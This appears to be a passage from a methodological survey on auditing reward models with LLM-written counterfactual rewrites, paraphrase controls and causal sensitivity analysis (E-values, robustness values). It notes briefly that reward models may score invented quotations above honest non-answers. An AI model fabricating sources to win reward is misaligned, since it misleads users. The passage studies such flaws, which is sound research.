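An honest answer to such a question is often a short statement that the assistant can't verify the event. Adding details can make this look like a real answer, and a reward model may well score answers above non-answers, whether or not the answers are true. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to change whether a response refused or complied.

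This instruction is hard to follow. In one of their examples of an unsourced quotation, the original answer says only that the assistant can't verify whether a patch enabled crossplay in Elden Ring. The rewrite adds that the developer, FromSoftware, stated "No crossplay changes." This also answers the user's question, which the original did not do, so the higher score could be for the quotation or for the answer.

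Wang and colleagues say they "cannot guarantee" that their rewrites change only the attribute. They see their method mainly as an inexpensive way to find problems early, and they recommend it to developers for that reason in their lay summary. An occasional false alarm may be tolerable for that purpose. A developer who learns that invented quotations raise the score has reason to act even if part of the effect comes from something else.

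### The paraphrase as a placebo

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) examines a similar problem in studies of language models' answers. To test a model for bias, researchers often change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and count how often the answer changes. But almost any edit may change the answer, so the count means little without a comparison. Yang and colleagues compare the targeted edit with a paraphrase, as a kind of placebo.

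In 919 medical exam questions from MedQA where the patient's gender doesn't matter, swapping the gender changed the answer of a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed it 14.1% of the time. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Gender may well affect the larger model's answers, but much less often than 7.4% of the time.

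The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the targeted edit does. In one experiment, the share of changed answers to a medical question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens (words or parts of words) altered by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate the share of tokens the targeted edit changes and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. They give GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts and tell it after each one how far off it was. If none succeeds, they use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

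For one patient who reported arm pain when sneezing, swapping the gender changed one of 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changed one token, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

The test then compares the two edits prompt by prompt:

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

Here $p_i$ is the original prompt, $p_i'$ is the version with the targeted edit, $p_i''$ is the paraphrase, and $d$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers move. A one-sided paired t-test tests whether the average $\Delta_i$ is above zero. For measures defined only for the whole dataset, such as the share of answers that change, Yang and colleagues repeatedly resample the prompts instead.

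Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a set of patient descriptions whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. They tested four edits on 100 descriptions: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty and adding colourful language. With three medical questions, two Llama models and five measures of change, this came to 120 tests. Only 5 were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model.

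That count makes the result look a little more one-sided than it is. Of the 120 tests, 72 used measures that rarely detected a moderate effect in Yang and colleagues' simulations. The other 48 used the two more powerful measures and produced 4 of the 5 significant results.

Many more effects would have passed a weaker control. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, and researchers sometimes check only that an effect exceeds this random variation. The effect did so in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

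Yang and colleagues used DiscrimEval, a benchmark for discrimination in yes-or-no decisions, to compare a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles across 70 scenarios. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" from the larger Llama model by 1.00 on average, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. But none of the 14 comparisons differed significantly from the paraphrase.

A test that rejects so many effects might be unable to detect any, so Yang and colleagues also tried it on an effect that had to exist. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase.

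The test can also detect a small effect if there is enough data. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and asked two Qwen models for each person's profession. Swapping from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Few answers changed, because the models were usually far too confident for a shift of that size to change their answer. For the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

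### From answers to reward scores

None of these experiments used a reward model, but reward scores probably need the same control. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models on inputs reworded in ways that should not affect which response is better. The models' accuracy fell substantially, sometimes to well below chance. In one example, changing a few words reversed a leading Skywork model's preference.

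The design is simpler with a reward model. A reward model that outputs a number gives the same text the same score each time, so there is no random variation to allow for. The auditor has the rewriter produce two versions of each response, $y'$ with the attribute added and $y''$ with only a matched paraphrase, and then compares how much each edit changed the score:

$$\big[R(x, y') - R(x, y)\big] - \big[R(x, y'') - R(x, y)\big] = R(x, y') - R(x, y'')$$

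Subtracting the paraphrase's effect cancels the original's score, as in RATE, and leaves a comparison between two texts by the same rewriter. In the closing-summary example, polish raised the estimated ATU from 2 to 2.3. If the paraphrase's polish also adds 0.3, the subtraction gives the correct ATU of 2. If the paraphrase is a lighter edit that adds only 0.1, the estimate is 2.2.

Unlike this version, most of Yang and colleagues' tests use $d$, which measures the size of a change and ignores its direction. Suppose that flattery raises every score by half a point, while paraphrases raise half of the scores by one point and lower the other half by one point. Flattery would fail a test based on size because the paraphrases cause larger changes. But the paraphrases have no effect on average, whereas training would consistently reward flattery. For a claim about an average treatment effect, the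 auditor should compare average signed changes.

The same point applies to the DiscrimEval result. An average shift of 1.00 in one direction would be surprising if the edit only disturbed the model at random, so some of those effects might pass a test that accounts for direction. The Bias-in-Bios analysis included such a test, which detected the gender effect more clearly than the other measures did.

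### Habits that rewriters share

Using three rewriters protects against a habit that only one of them has. If all three share the habit, their results will agree but be wrong. There is reason to expect some shared habits, because commercial language models are trained on overlapping data in similar ways.

Fein and colleagues found that a rewriter's style could be an artifact. They measured how typical a text is of a language model's writing by comparing the probability that model assigns to it with the probabilities other models assign. The scores of all five reward models they tested, including Skywork-V2-8B, correlated with this measure. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. They could not test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, whose probabilities are not available, but they think it plausible that reward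 models are similarly sensitive to those models' styles.

Comparing rewriters would reveal a reward for GPT-5 mini's style alone, but not a reward for traits that GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast share. All three may well have improved the prose slightly, despite instructions to leave mistakes alone, because the answers they edited came from older and often much smaller models.

The instruction to add an attribute can also force the same off-target change on every rewriter. One user in Wang and colleagues' data asked how to sneak into a sold-out concert, and the original answer was "I can't fulfill that request." The attribute to add was a description of common mistakes that get people caught. The rewrite keeps the refusal and adds a sentence about nervous behaviour and mismatched identification, which takes the answer from 5 words to 29. The rewriters were told to keep the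 length about the same, but no rewriter could do that here. The rewrite's higher score might be due to the tips, or to having any relevant sentence after a curt refusal.

Testing an attribute in both directions can expose some of these shared changes. *RewardExplainer* counts an explanation as confirmed only if adding the behaviour raises one response's score and removing it lowers the other's. If the behaviour were irrelevant and every rewrite added a little polish, both scores would rise and the explanation would fail. In the system's best result, 65% of the explanations passed when the rewriter added the behaviour and 59% passed when it removed it, but only 48% passed both tests.

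Even then, an irrelevant behaviour might pass. The system removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, whose score is partly due to lucky wording. Almost any edit to that response may therefore tend to lower its score, and almost any edit to the lower-scoring one may tend to raise it. Paraphrasing both responses would show how often this happens.

### What a paraphrase leaves out

A control edit works only if it introduces the same artifact as the targeted edit. A paraphrase of "I can't fulfill that request" is still a curt refusal, so its score might barely move, and the auditor would attribute the entire gain from the 29-word version to the tips about getting caught. Yang and colleagues also used a control that adds an irrelevant sentence to each prompt. For this case, a relevant sentence of the same length, but without the tips, would be a better control than a paraphrase. But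 the auditor has to suspect that length is the problem to choose it. A control edit tests only for artifacts that its designer has thought of or that happen to accompany both edits.

The matching also works poorly for large edits. When the targeted edit changed no more than 5% of the tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within the tolerance. When it changed more than 20%, only 43 of 196 did, and the others fell short by 27 percentage points on average. Swapping a patient's gender is a small edit, but many attributes that reward-model auditors care about, such as length and structure, require large ones. For length, a matched control may not exist, because a paraphrase that doubles an answer's length changes the attribute under study.

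A heavy paraphrase may also change the meaning. For the patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, the colourful version was so much longer than the original that the paraphrase needed 222 token changes to match it. GPT-5.2 made 142, partly by inventing symptoms. Its version says that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient never said. A model should respond to that difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such paraphrases make their test too strict, because the targeted edit then has to have a larger effect than a real change in meaning.

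With signed reward scores, the error can instead make the attribute's effect look larger than it is. This happens when a paraphrase drops a useful fact from an answer, which lowers the score being subtracted.

A non-significant result is also weak evidence that an effect is absent. Yang and colleagues say their negative results mean only that an effect is indistinguishable from a paraphrase's. Tests with 70 or 100 cases each could easily miss a modest bias.

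An auditor could combine the two practices by having each of three rewriters produce a matched paraphrase as well as the targeted edit. Subtracting the paraphrase's score would remove the effect of any polish a rewriter adds to every text, and comparing the three results would reveal habits peculiar to one rewriter. An off-target change, like the 24 extra words in the refusal, would still bias the estimate if all three rewriters made it in the targeted edit but not in the paraphrase.

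## The view that studies should report how much hidden bias a result can survive

Suppose three rewriters all lengthen a curt refusal whenever they add an attribute to it, and the auditor never thinks of a control edit that would reveal this. The estimate is then biased, and the auditor cannot tell from the data. Statisticians have long faced the same problem in studies of people, where those who received a treatment may differ from those who did not in some way nobody recorded. One response is a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers calculate how strong the hidden variable would have to be to change their conclusion. Readers can then judge whether a variable that strong is plausible.

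Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, explain why ordinary checks cannot rule out hidden bias. Researchers often test whether the treated and untreated groups look alike on recorded characteristics, or run placebo tests, much as an auditor might use a paraphrase. A study free of hidden bias should pass these tests, but a study with hidden bias may pass them too, because the bias can come from variables that the tests do not include. Every causal claim depends on some assumption that researchers cannot check with data. A sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that there is no hidden bias with the weaker assumption that any hidden bias is no stronger than a stated level, which people can debate in specific terms.

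### Smoking and the unknown factor X

By the 1950s, studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, lists the objections sceptics raised. The hardest to answer was that some unmeasured characteristic X might cause lung cancer and make people more likely to smoke. Without controlled experiments on people, nobody could rule X out. In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in 2009) by working out what X would have to be like to explain the difference in cancer rates.

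The simplest version of the argument needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that X multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by $k$, and that a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers have X. The risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers is then

$$RR = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,p_1}{1 + (k-1)\,p_0}$$

This ratio cannot exceed $k$ or $p_1/p_0$. To produce a risk ratio of 9, X would therefore have to multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had X, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. If 20% of non-smokers had it, X could not explain the association even if every smoker had it. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so X could explain their risk only if at most 1.7% of non-smokers had it.

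Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that nobody had found or even suggested such an agent. This didn't prove that X didn't exist, but a sceptic now had to propose something that met these requirements. The argument works because the association is so strong. If smokers had only 1.2 times the risk of non-smokers, an X that doubled the risk and was present in half of smokers and a quarter of non-smokers would have been enough to explain the difference, and a sceptic could have suggested one much more easily.

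The calculation dealt with only one of the objections. Another was that the studies might have enrolled unusually healthy non-smokers. According to Zwahlen, Cornfield and colleagues replied that if the non-smokers had merely been healthier at the start, the gap in death rates would have narrowed as the studies went on, but the association grew stronger.

### Matched pairs and Rosenbaum's Γ

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a version for studies that pair each treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded characteristics. If chance had decided which member of each pair got the treatment, as if by a coin toss, researchers could calculate how surprising their results would be under the assumption that the treatment does nothing. A hidden variable could make the coin unfair. Rosenbaum's parameter Γ (gamma) limits how unfair it can be. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted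 variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, defines it as a bound on the ratio between the two members' odds of treatment. If their probabilities of treatment are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, then

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

When Γ is 1, both members of a pair have the same odds of treatment, so each is equally likely to be the treated one. When Γ is 2, one member's odds may be up to twice the other's. Since exactly one of them got the treatment, the probability that it was a particular member lies between $1/(1+\Gamma)$ and $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$, or between one third and two thirds when Γ is 2.

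In an invented example, the treated member did better in all ten pairs. If the treatment does nothing and the coin is fair, the chance of this is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001. If Γ = 2, the member who was going to do better anyway had, in the worst case, a two-thirds chance of getting the treatment in every pair, and the probability rises to $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.017. With Γ = 3 it is $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 0.056. The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 2.9. The researchers can report that a hidden variable would have to nearly triple one member's odds of treatment to account for their result.

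Γ limits how strongly the hidden variable affects who gets the treatment, but not how well it predicts the outcome. The worst case in the example assumes that the variable perfectly predicts which member will do better. Few real variables do, so the test tends to make results look more fragile than they are. *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits* (Hosman, Hansen and Holland, 2010) makes this criticism of any analysis that considers only the hidden variable's link with the treatment.

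Γ also fits a rewriting study poorly. The auditor decides which of two versions of the same answer gets the attribute, so hidden factors can't skew that assignment. The bias comes from the rewriter's other changes. Γ would suit an audit that matched existing responses with and without the attribute.

### The E-value

Many early extensions of Cornfield's argument required assumptions about the hidden variable, for instance that it had only two values, or that there was only one such variable. Critics could fairly object that researchers were making new untestable assumptions to assess the old one. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a bound that needs none of these. It uses two numbers. $RR_{EU}$ measures how unevenly the hidden variable is spread between the treated and the untreated. If 40% of one group smoke and 20% of the other, it is 2.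 $RR_{UD}$ is the largest factor by which the hidden variable could multiply the risk of the outcome. Together they can change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

$$B = \frac{RR_{UD} \times RR_{EU}}{RR_{UD} + RR_{EU} - 1}$$

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) applies this to a study of infant deaths. Babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were only breastfed, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The study adjusted for family income and education, among other things, but had no data on whether the mothers smoked. Suppose smoking quadruples the risk of such a death and is twice as common among mothers who use formula. Then B is 8/5 = 1.6, and adjusting for smoking could not lower the risk ratio below 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4.

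A reader may suspect that the researchers chose the values 4 and 2 because they make the result look safe. VanderWeele and Ding therefore propose a summary that requires no choice. They set the two numbers equal, call their common value $E$, and calculate how large it must be for B to equal the observed risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{E^2}{2E - 1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

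The E-value is how strongly a hidden variable would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio of 2, it is $2 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.41, so each link would need a risk ratio of 3.41. If one link is weaker than that, the other must be stronger. For a risk ratio below 1, researchers take its inverse first.

For Cornfield's risk ratio of 9, the E-value is about 17.5. The original argument showed that both links had to be at least 9, and Ding and VanderWeele's bound adds that at least one of them had to be 17.5 or more. For example, a factor X that multiplied the risk of cancer exactly ninefold would have to be infinitely more common among smokers. In a cohort of 187,783 men, VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 20.9 for the effect of regular smoking on deaths from lung cancer.

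To allow for chance, researchers can apply the same formula to the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. In the study of infant deaths, the E-value is 7.3 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower limit of the interval. If the interval includes 1, its E-value is 1, because the result is not statistically significant even without hidden bias. For example, *Secondhand smoke exposure and current tobacco and/or nicotine use among adolescents* reports a risk ratio of 1.73 for Kenya, with an E-value of 2.86, but the interval runs from 0.98 to 3.07, so the interval's E-value is 1.

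E-values and p-values can rank findings in opposite orders. VanderWeele and Ding compare two reported benefits of breastfeeding. The risk ratio for childhood leukaemia is 0.80 with a p-value below 0.001, and the odds ratio for ovarian cancer in the mother is 0.5 with a p-value of 0.006. Chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result than for the ovarian cancer result. But the leukaemia result has an E-value of only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer, so a much weaker hidden variable could explain it. More data can lower the p-value of a weak association without making the association stronger.

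Two studies with the same E-value may also differ in how convincing they are, because the E-value measures how strong a hidden variable would have to be beyond everything the study adjusted for. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for income, education, occupation and wealth than in one that recorded only whether the mother went to college, because the first study leaves fewer hidden variables that could be that strong.

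The E-value is awkward for reward models because it is built on ratios of risks. A reward has no natural zero, so the ratio of two average rewards is meaningless. For continuous outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding convert an effect of $d$ standard deviations into an approximate risk ratio of $e^{0.91d}$. In one study, men exposed to phenobarbital before birth had intelligence scores 0.42 standard deviations lower, which converts to a risk ratio of about 1.46 and an E-value of 2.28. An auditor could do the same with standardised rewards, but the conversion relies on two approximations and further assumptions about the data. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recommends Cornfield's approach mainly for binary outcomes.

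### Bias as impact times imbalance

Cinelli and Hazlett work with linear regression, which handles continuous outcomes directly. A linear regression predicts an outcome $Y$ from a weighted sum of other variables. Suppose that the right regression would include the treatment $D$, the recorded characteristics $X$ and a hidden variable $Z$:

$$Y = \tau D + X\beta + \gamma Z + \varepsilon$$

The researchers want $\tau$, the effect of the treatment. They have no data on $Z$, so they leave it out and get a different coefficient:

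$$\tau_{\text{res}} = \tau + \gamma\delta$$

The bias is the product $\gamma\delta$. Cinelli and Hazlett call $\gamma$ the "impact" of the hidden variable $Z$, which is how much the outcome differs when $Z$ is one unit higher. They call $\delta$ its "imbalance", which is how much $Z$ differs between treated and untreated cases that are otherwise alike.

Their running example is a survey of refugees from Darfur. People who had been injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. A sceptic might say that bombs were more likely to hit the centre of a village, and that people who lived there already had different views. Suppose that injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to have lived in the centre. People from the centre would then have to score about 0.4 higher to explain the whole result. The villages were small and fairly homogeneous,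 so a difference that large is hard to believe.

The formula also describes the invented example of the closing summaries, where each rewrite added polish worth 0.3 points. Rewrites made up 20 of the 100 versions with a summary and 80 of the 100 without one. The imbalance in polish is therefore 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and multiplying it by the impact of 0.3 gives a bias of −0.18, which is the difference between the estimated ATE of 0.62 and the true 0.8.

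Polish is a convenient hidden variable because it comes with a unit. Most do not. A political attitude has no natural scale, and doubling the scale would halve its impact and double its imbalance. Several hidden variables might also act together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore restate the bias in terms of shares of variation, which do not depend on units. $R^2_{D\sim Z|X}$ is the share of the variation in the treatment that $Z$ explains, out of what the recorded characteristics leave unexplained. $R^2_{Y\sim Z|D,X}$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that $Z$ explains, out of what the treatment and the recorded characteristics leave unexplained. These are called partial $R^2$ values, and the size of the bias is

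$$|\text{bias}| = \text{se}(\tau_{\text{res}})\sqrt{\text{df}\;\frac{R^2_{Y\sim Z|D,X}\;R^2_{D\sim Z|X}}{1 - R^2_{D\sim Z|X}}}$$

Here se is the standard error of the estimate and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. Regression software reports both. Hosman and colleagues had earlier written the bias as the standard error times two associations, but they measured the association with the treatment by a t-value, which grows with the sample size.

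The formula covers several hidden variables at once. Spelling, formatting and tone, for example, can be combined into a single variable, with each weighted by its effect on the outcome. Leaving out all three causes the same bias as leaving out this combination, and that bias can't exceed what the formula gives for the group. The group can also include squared terms and interactions.

### The robustness value

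Few researchers were using sensitivity analysis when Cinelli and Hazlett wrote. In three leading political science journals, they found 64 papers from 2017 that clearly described a strategy for identifying a causal effect without a randomised experiment. Only four of these included a formal sensitivity analysis. They thought one obstacle was the lack of a simple number to put in a table, so they proposed the robustness value.

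Let $f = |t|/\sqrt{\text{df}}$, where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error. The bias equals the whole estimate when the square root of $R^2_{Y\sim Z|D,X}\,R^2_{D\sim Z|X}/(1-R^2_{D\sim Z|X})$ equals $f$. If both partial $R^2$ values are the same number, RV, this condition becomes

$$\frac{RV}{\sqrt{1-RV}} = f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

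Take an estimate with $t = 10$ and 2,500 degrees of freedom. Then $f = 10/50 = 0.2$, and

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{0.0016 + 0.16} - 0.04\right) \approx 0.181$$

A hidden variable could reduce the estimate to zero if it explains 18.1% of the remaining variation in the treatment and 18.1% of that in the outcome, but not if it explains less than 18.1% of each. The percentage is neither the share of the effect that is due to bias nor the probability that the finding is wrong. A partial $R^2$ of 18.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, which may be easier to interpret.

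A weaker variable can still make the result statistically insignificant. To find how strong it must be, Cinelli and Hazlett divide the critical t-value by the square root of df − 1 and subtract that from $f$. At the 5% level this leaves about 0.2 − 0.039 = 0.161, for which the same formula gives 14.8%.

A hidden variable could also exceed the robustness value for the treatment or the outcome but not both, in which case the auditor has to return to the formula for the bias. In this example, a variable that explains 5% of the treatment and 60% of the outcome would remove about 89% of the estimate. One that explains 5% and 80% would reverse its sign. In the most extreme case, a hidden variable that explains all the remaining variation in the outcome needs to explain only 3.8% of the treatment to reduce the estimate to zero. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting this figure as well.

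For the Darfur survey, with $t = 4.18$ and 783 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 13.9% for reducing the estimate to zero and 7.6% for making it statistically insignificant. Gender strongly influenced whom the militia targeted. A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain about 12% of the outcome and 1% of the treatment, and adjusting for it would leave 77% of the estimate.

The robustness value depends on the size of the effect relative to the remaining variation, so collecting more data doesn't improve it. If the same t-value of 10 came from 250,000 observations, $f$ would be 0.02 and the robustness value only about 2%. This matters for reward models because scoring another thousand responses is easy, so an auditor can get a tiny p-value for an effect that a very weak artifact could explain.

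The percentages also depend on which variation the researchers count. Strezhnev re-examined a study of how a county's exposure to rising seas affects its residents' views on climate policy. The study's published robustness value, calculated from individuals' survey answers, was 7.4%. But everyone in a county has the same exposure, so only hidden variables that differ between counties could bias the result. Only about a third of the remaining variation in the answers was between counties. After correcting for this, Strezhnev obtained 12.7%, so the study was more robust than its published value indicated.

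### Beyond linear regression

A linear regression summarises the effect in one coefficient, which can be misleading when the effect varies from case to case. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the approach to flexible models, including those that researchers fit with machine learning. They use the fact that many causal quantities, including the average treatment effect, can be written as a weighted average of predicted outcomes. For a treatment that people either get or don't get, the weights depend on each person's probability of getting it. A study that lacks the hidden variable makes errors in both the predictions and the weights. If $g$ and $\alpha$ are the correct predictions and weights, and $g_s$ and $\alpha_s$ are the ones the study can estimate, the difference between the true effect $\theta$ and the estimated effect $\theta_s$ is the average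 product of the two errors:

$$\theta - \theta_s = \mathbb{E}\big[(g - g_s)(\alpha - \alpha_s)\big], \qquad |\theta - \theta_s| = |\rho|\, C_Y\, C_D\, S$$

The data determine the scale $S$, and researchers must judge the rest. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden variable $U$ explains. $C_D$ measures how much $U$ changes the weights, which for the average treatment effect depends on how much more precisely one could predict the treatment by knowing $U$. $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. A hidden variable can strongly affect both the outcome and the weights without causing any bias. Suppose people with very high or very low values of $U$ get more of the treatment, while the outcome rises steadily with $U$. If $U$ is symmetric around zero, the errors at the two ends cancel and $\rho$ is zero. Researchers who don't want to rely on this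 cancellation can set $|\rho|$ to 1, its worst value, as Chernozhukov and colleagues do in their version of the robustness value. Their robustness value is the smallest limit on both partial $R^2$ measures at which the confidence bound for the effect includes zero (or another chosen value).

They test the theory by estimating whether access to a 401(k), an American employer retirement savings plan, makes people wealthier. Eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others. Adjusting for income, age and other characteristics reduced the difference to about $9,000 in a partly linear model and $8,000 in a fully flexible one. The robustness values at the 5% level were 5.4% and 4.5%, respectively.

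Chernozhukov and colleagues were concerned about unrecorded differences between firms. Some employers add their own money to the plan, often up to 5% of salary. From the size of these contributions, the researchers estimated that the differences could explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets, and they assumed about 3% for the remaining variation in eligibility. Both figures are below the robustness values, even though those values look low. In the partly linear model, the bias would be at most about $4,200, and the lower confidence limit after allowing for it would still be about $2,500.

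Their approach also requires a weaker assumption than Γ does, because Γ has to cover the most extreme pair in the data. If a hidden variable nearly determines the treatment for a few unusual people, Γ can be infinite even though the variable hardly matters for anyone else. The bias in an average effect depends on averages, so a few extreme cases need not make their bound useless. Lin and colleagues have since used the theory to bound the effects of wording.

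### Whether the hidden variable exists

None of these tools can show that the hidden variable is absent. The guide to *sensemakr*, a free program that does Cinelli and Hazlett's calculations, warns that the results don't show whether a confounder of the required strength exists. In the Darfur study, the argument against such a confounder is that aircraft dropped crude, unguided bombs and the militia had little information about individual villagers. A reader who knew nothing about the attacks could not tell whether 13.9% was reassuring.

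Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a threshold that a study must reach, because a robustness value of 15% could be reassuring in a study where researchers know nearly everything that determined who got the treatment, and mean little in a study where they don't. VanderWeele and Ding also refuse to set one for the E-value, because they have seen the harm done by treating p = 0.05 as a dividing line. They warn against reading a low E-value as evidence that there is no effect. It means only that a weak hidden variable could explain the result, and there may be no such variable. An E-value also doesn't cover other problems, such as measurement error or researchers who report only their significant results.

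Unlike control edits, these methods account for artifacts that nobody has thought of. But somebody still has to judge whether an artifact strong enough to explain the result is plausible. Cornfield's readers could draw on decades of medical research to judge whether any trait was nine times as common among smokers. Auditors have had much less time to learn what rewriters change by accident and how strongly reward models respond to it.

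## A method for bounding the effects of wording

Researchers studying people can list traits such as age, income and education, and readers can then ask how strong an unlisted trait would have to be to change the result. Texts have no such list of traits, so Lin and colleagues adapted the theory of Chernozhukov and colleagues to text. They estimate how an attribute of a text affects its readers, then calculate how far the language missing from their statistical model could move the estimate.

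### Splitting the text in two

Lin and colleagues separate the attribute from everything else in a text $X$ (here the whole text, not a prompt). They write $a(X) = 1$ if the text has the attribute and $a(X) = 0$ if it doesn't, and $a^c(X)$ for the other language. The effect they want is an ATE, with a reader's response $Y$ in place of the reward:

$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1, a^c(X)) - Y(0, a^c(X))\big]$$

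They call this the isolated effect. The "natural" effect also includes the influence of whatever language usually accompanies the attribute. Averaging only over texts that have the attribute gives an isolated ATT.

Nobody rewrites anything in this method. Each text exists in one version, so the comparison has to be between different texts whose other language is similar. Lin and colleagues use two tools to make it. One is an outcome model $g$, which predicts the response from the attribute and the other language. The other is a set of weights. If $p$ is the probability that a text has the attribute, given its other language, the weight $\gamma$ is $1/p$ for a text that has it and $-1/(1-p)$ for a text that lacks it. A text with an unusual combination of features gets a large weight because it has to stand in for many similar texts that the data lack. The estimate combines the two tools:

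$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[g(1, a^c(X)) - g(0, a^c(X))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,(Y - g(a(X), a^c(X)))\big]$$

The first term is the average difference that the outcome model predicts, and the second uses the weights to correct for that model's errors. The estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the weights are correct.

Both tools require the other language to be represented as a list of numbers. A complete list would be almost endless, so researchers use a shorter description, $a^c_s(X)$. It might come from a lexicon, which sorts words into categories such as family or money, or from an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the text. Any such description loses some information. If the lexicon has no category for sarcasm, for instance, the estimated effect of slang may include part of the effect of sarcasm.

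### The bound

Let $\tau_s$ be the effect that the study would estimate from the short description if it had unlimited data. The bias from the missing language is at most

$$|\tau_s - \tau^*|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2\,\nu^2\,C_Y^2\,C_D^2$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\sigma^2$ is the outcome model's average squared error in predicting the response. Lin and colleagues call it "fidelity", although a smaller value is better.
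- $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight. They call it "overlap", and again a smaller value is better.
- $C_Y^2$ is the share of $\sigma^2$ that the missing language would explain.
- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which $\nu^2$ would grow if the weights took the missing language into account.

Researchers can estimate $\sigma^2$ and $\nu^2$ from the data, but they must set $C_Y$ and $C_D$ by judgment. The bound assumes the worst case for $|\rho|$, the absolute correlation between the errors in the outcome model and in the weights, by setting it to 1.

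The bias can equal the whole estimate once $C_Y C_D$ reaches

$$RV = \left|\frac{\tau_s}{\sigma\nu}\right|$$

which is Lin and colleagues' robustness value. As an invented example, take an estimated effect of 0.5 with $\sigma = 2$ and $\nu = 2.5$. The robustness value is 0.5/5 = 0.1. Missing language could reduce the effect to zero if it explained 10% of the remaining variation in the response and also increased the average squared weight by 10%.

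This number has the same name as the percentage that Cinelli and Hazlett proposed for linear regression, but it is on a different scale. It corresponds to $f$, the quantity from which they calculate their percentage. The two are close when small, with 0.1 converting to 9.5%, but they diverge as they grow, and 1.5 converts to 75%. Lin and colleagues' value also does not account for sampling error, while Chernozhukov and colleagues' version does.

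### Fidelity against overlap

A richer description of the text usually predicts the response better, which reduces $\sigma^2$. But it also makes the attribute easier to guess, which makes some of the weights very large. For texts with a given $p$, the average squared weight is $1/(p(1-p))$. If $p$ is 0.2 or 0.8 for every text, $\nu^2$ is 6.25 and $\nu$ is 2.5, as in the example. If a richer description moves every $p$ to 0.01 or 0.99, $\nu^2$ rises to 101 and $\nu$ to about 10. Even if $\sigma$ fell from 2 to 1.6, the robustness value would drop from 0.1 to about 0.03.

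Neubrander and colleagues prove that overlap must be small when a classifier can accurately guess the attribute from the description. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve at this task. Then at most $R/\alpha$ of the texts have a $p$ between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If a classifier is wrong about only 1% of texts, at most 10% of them can have a $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

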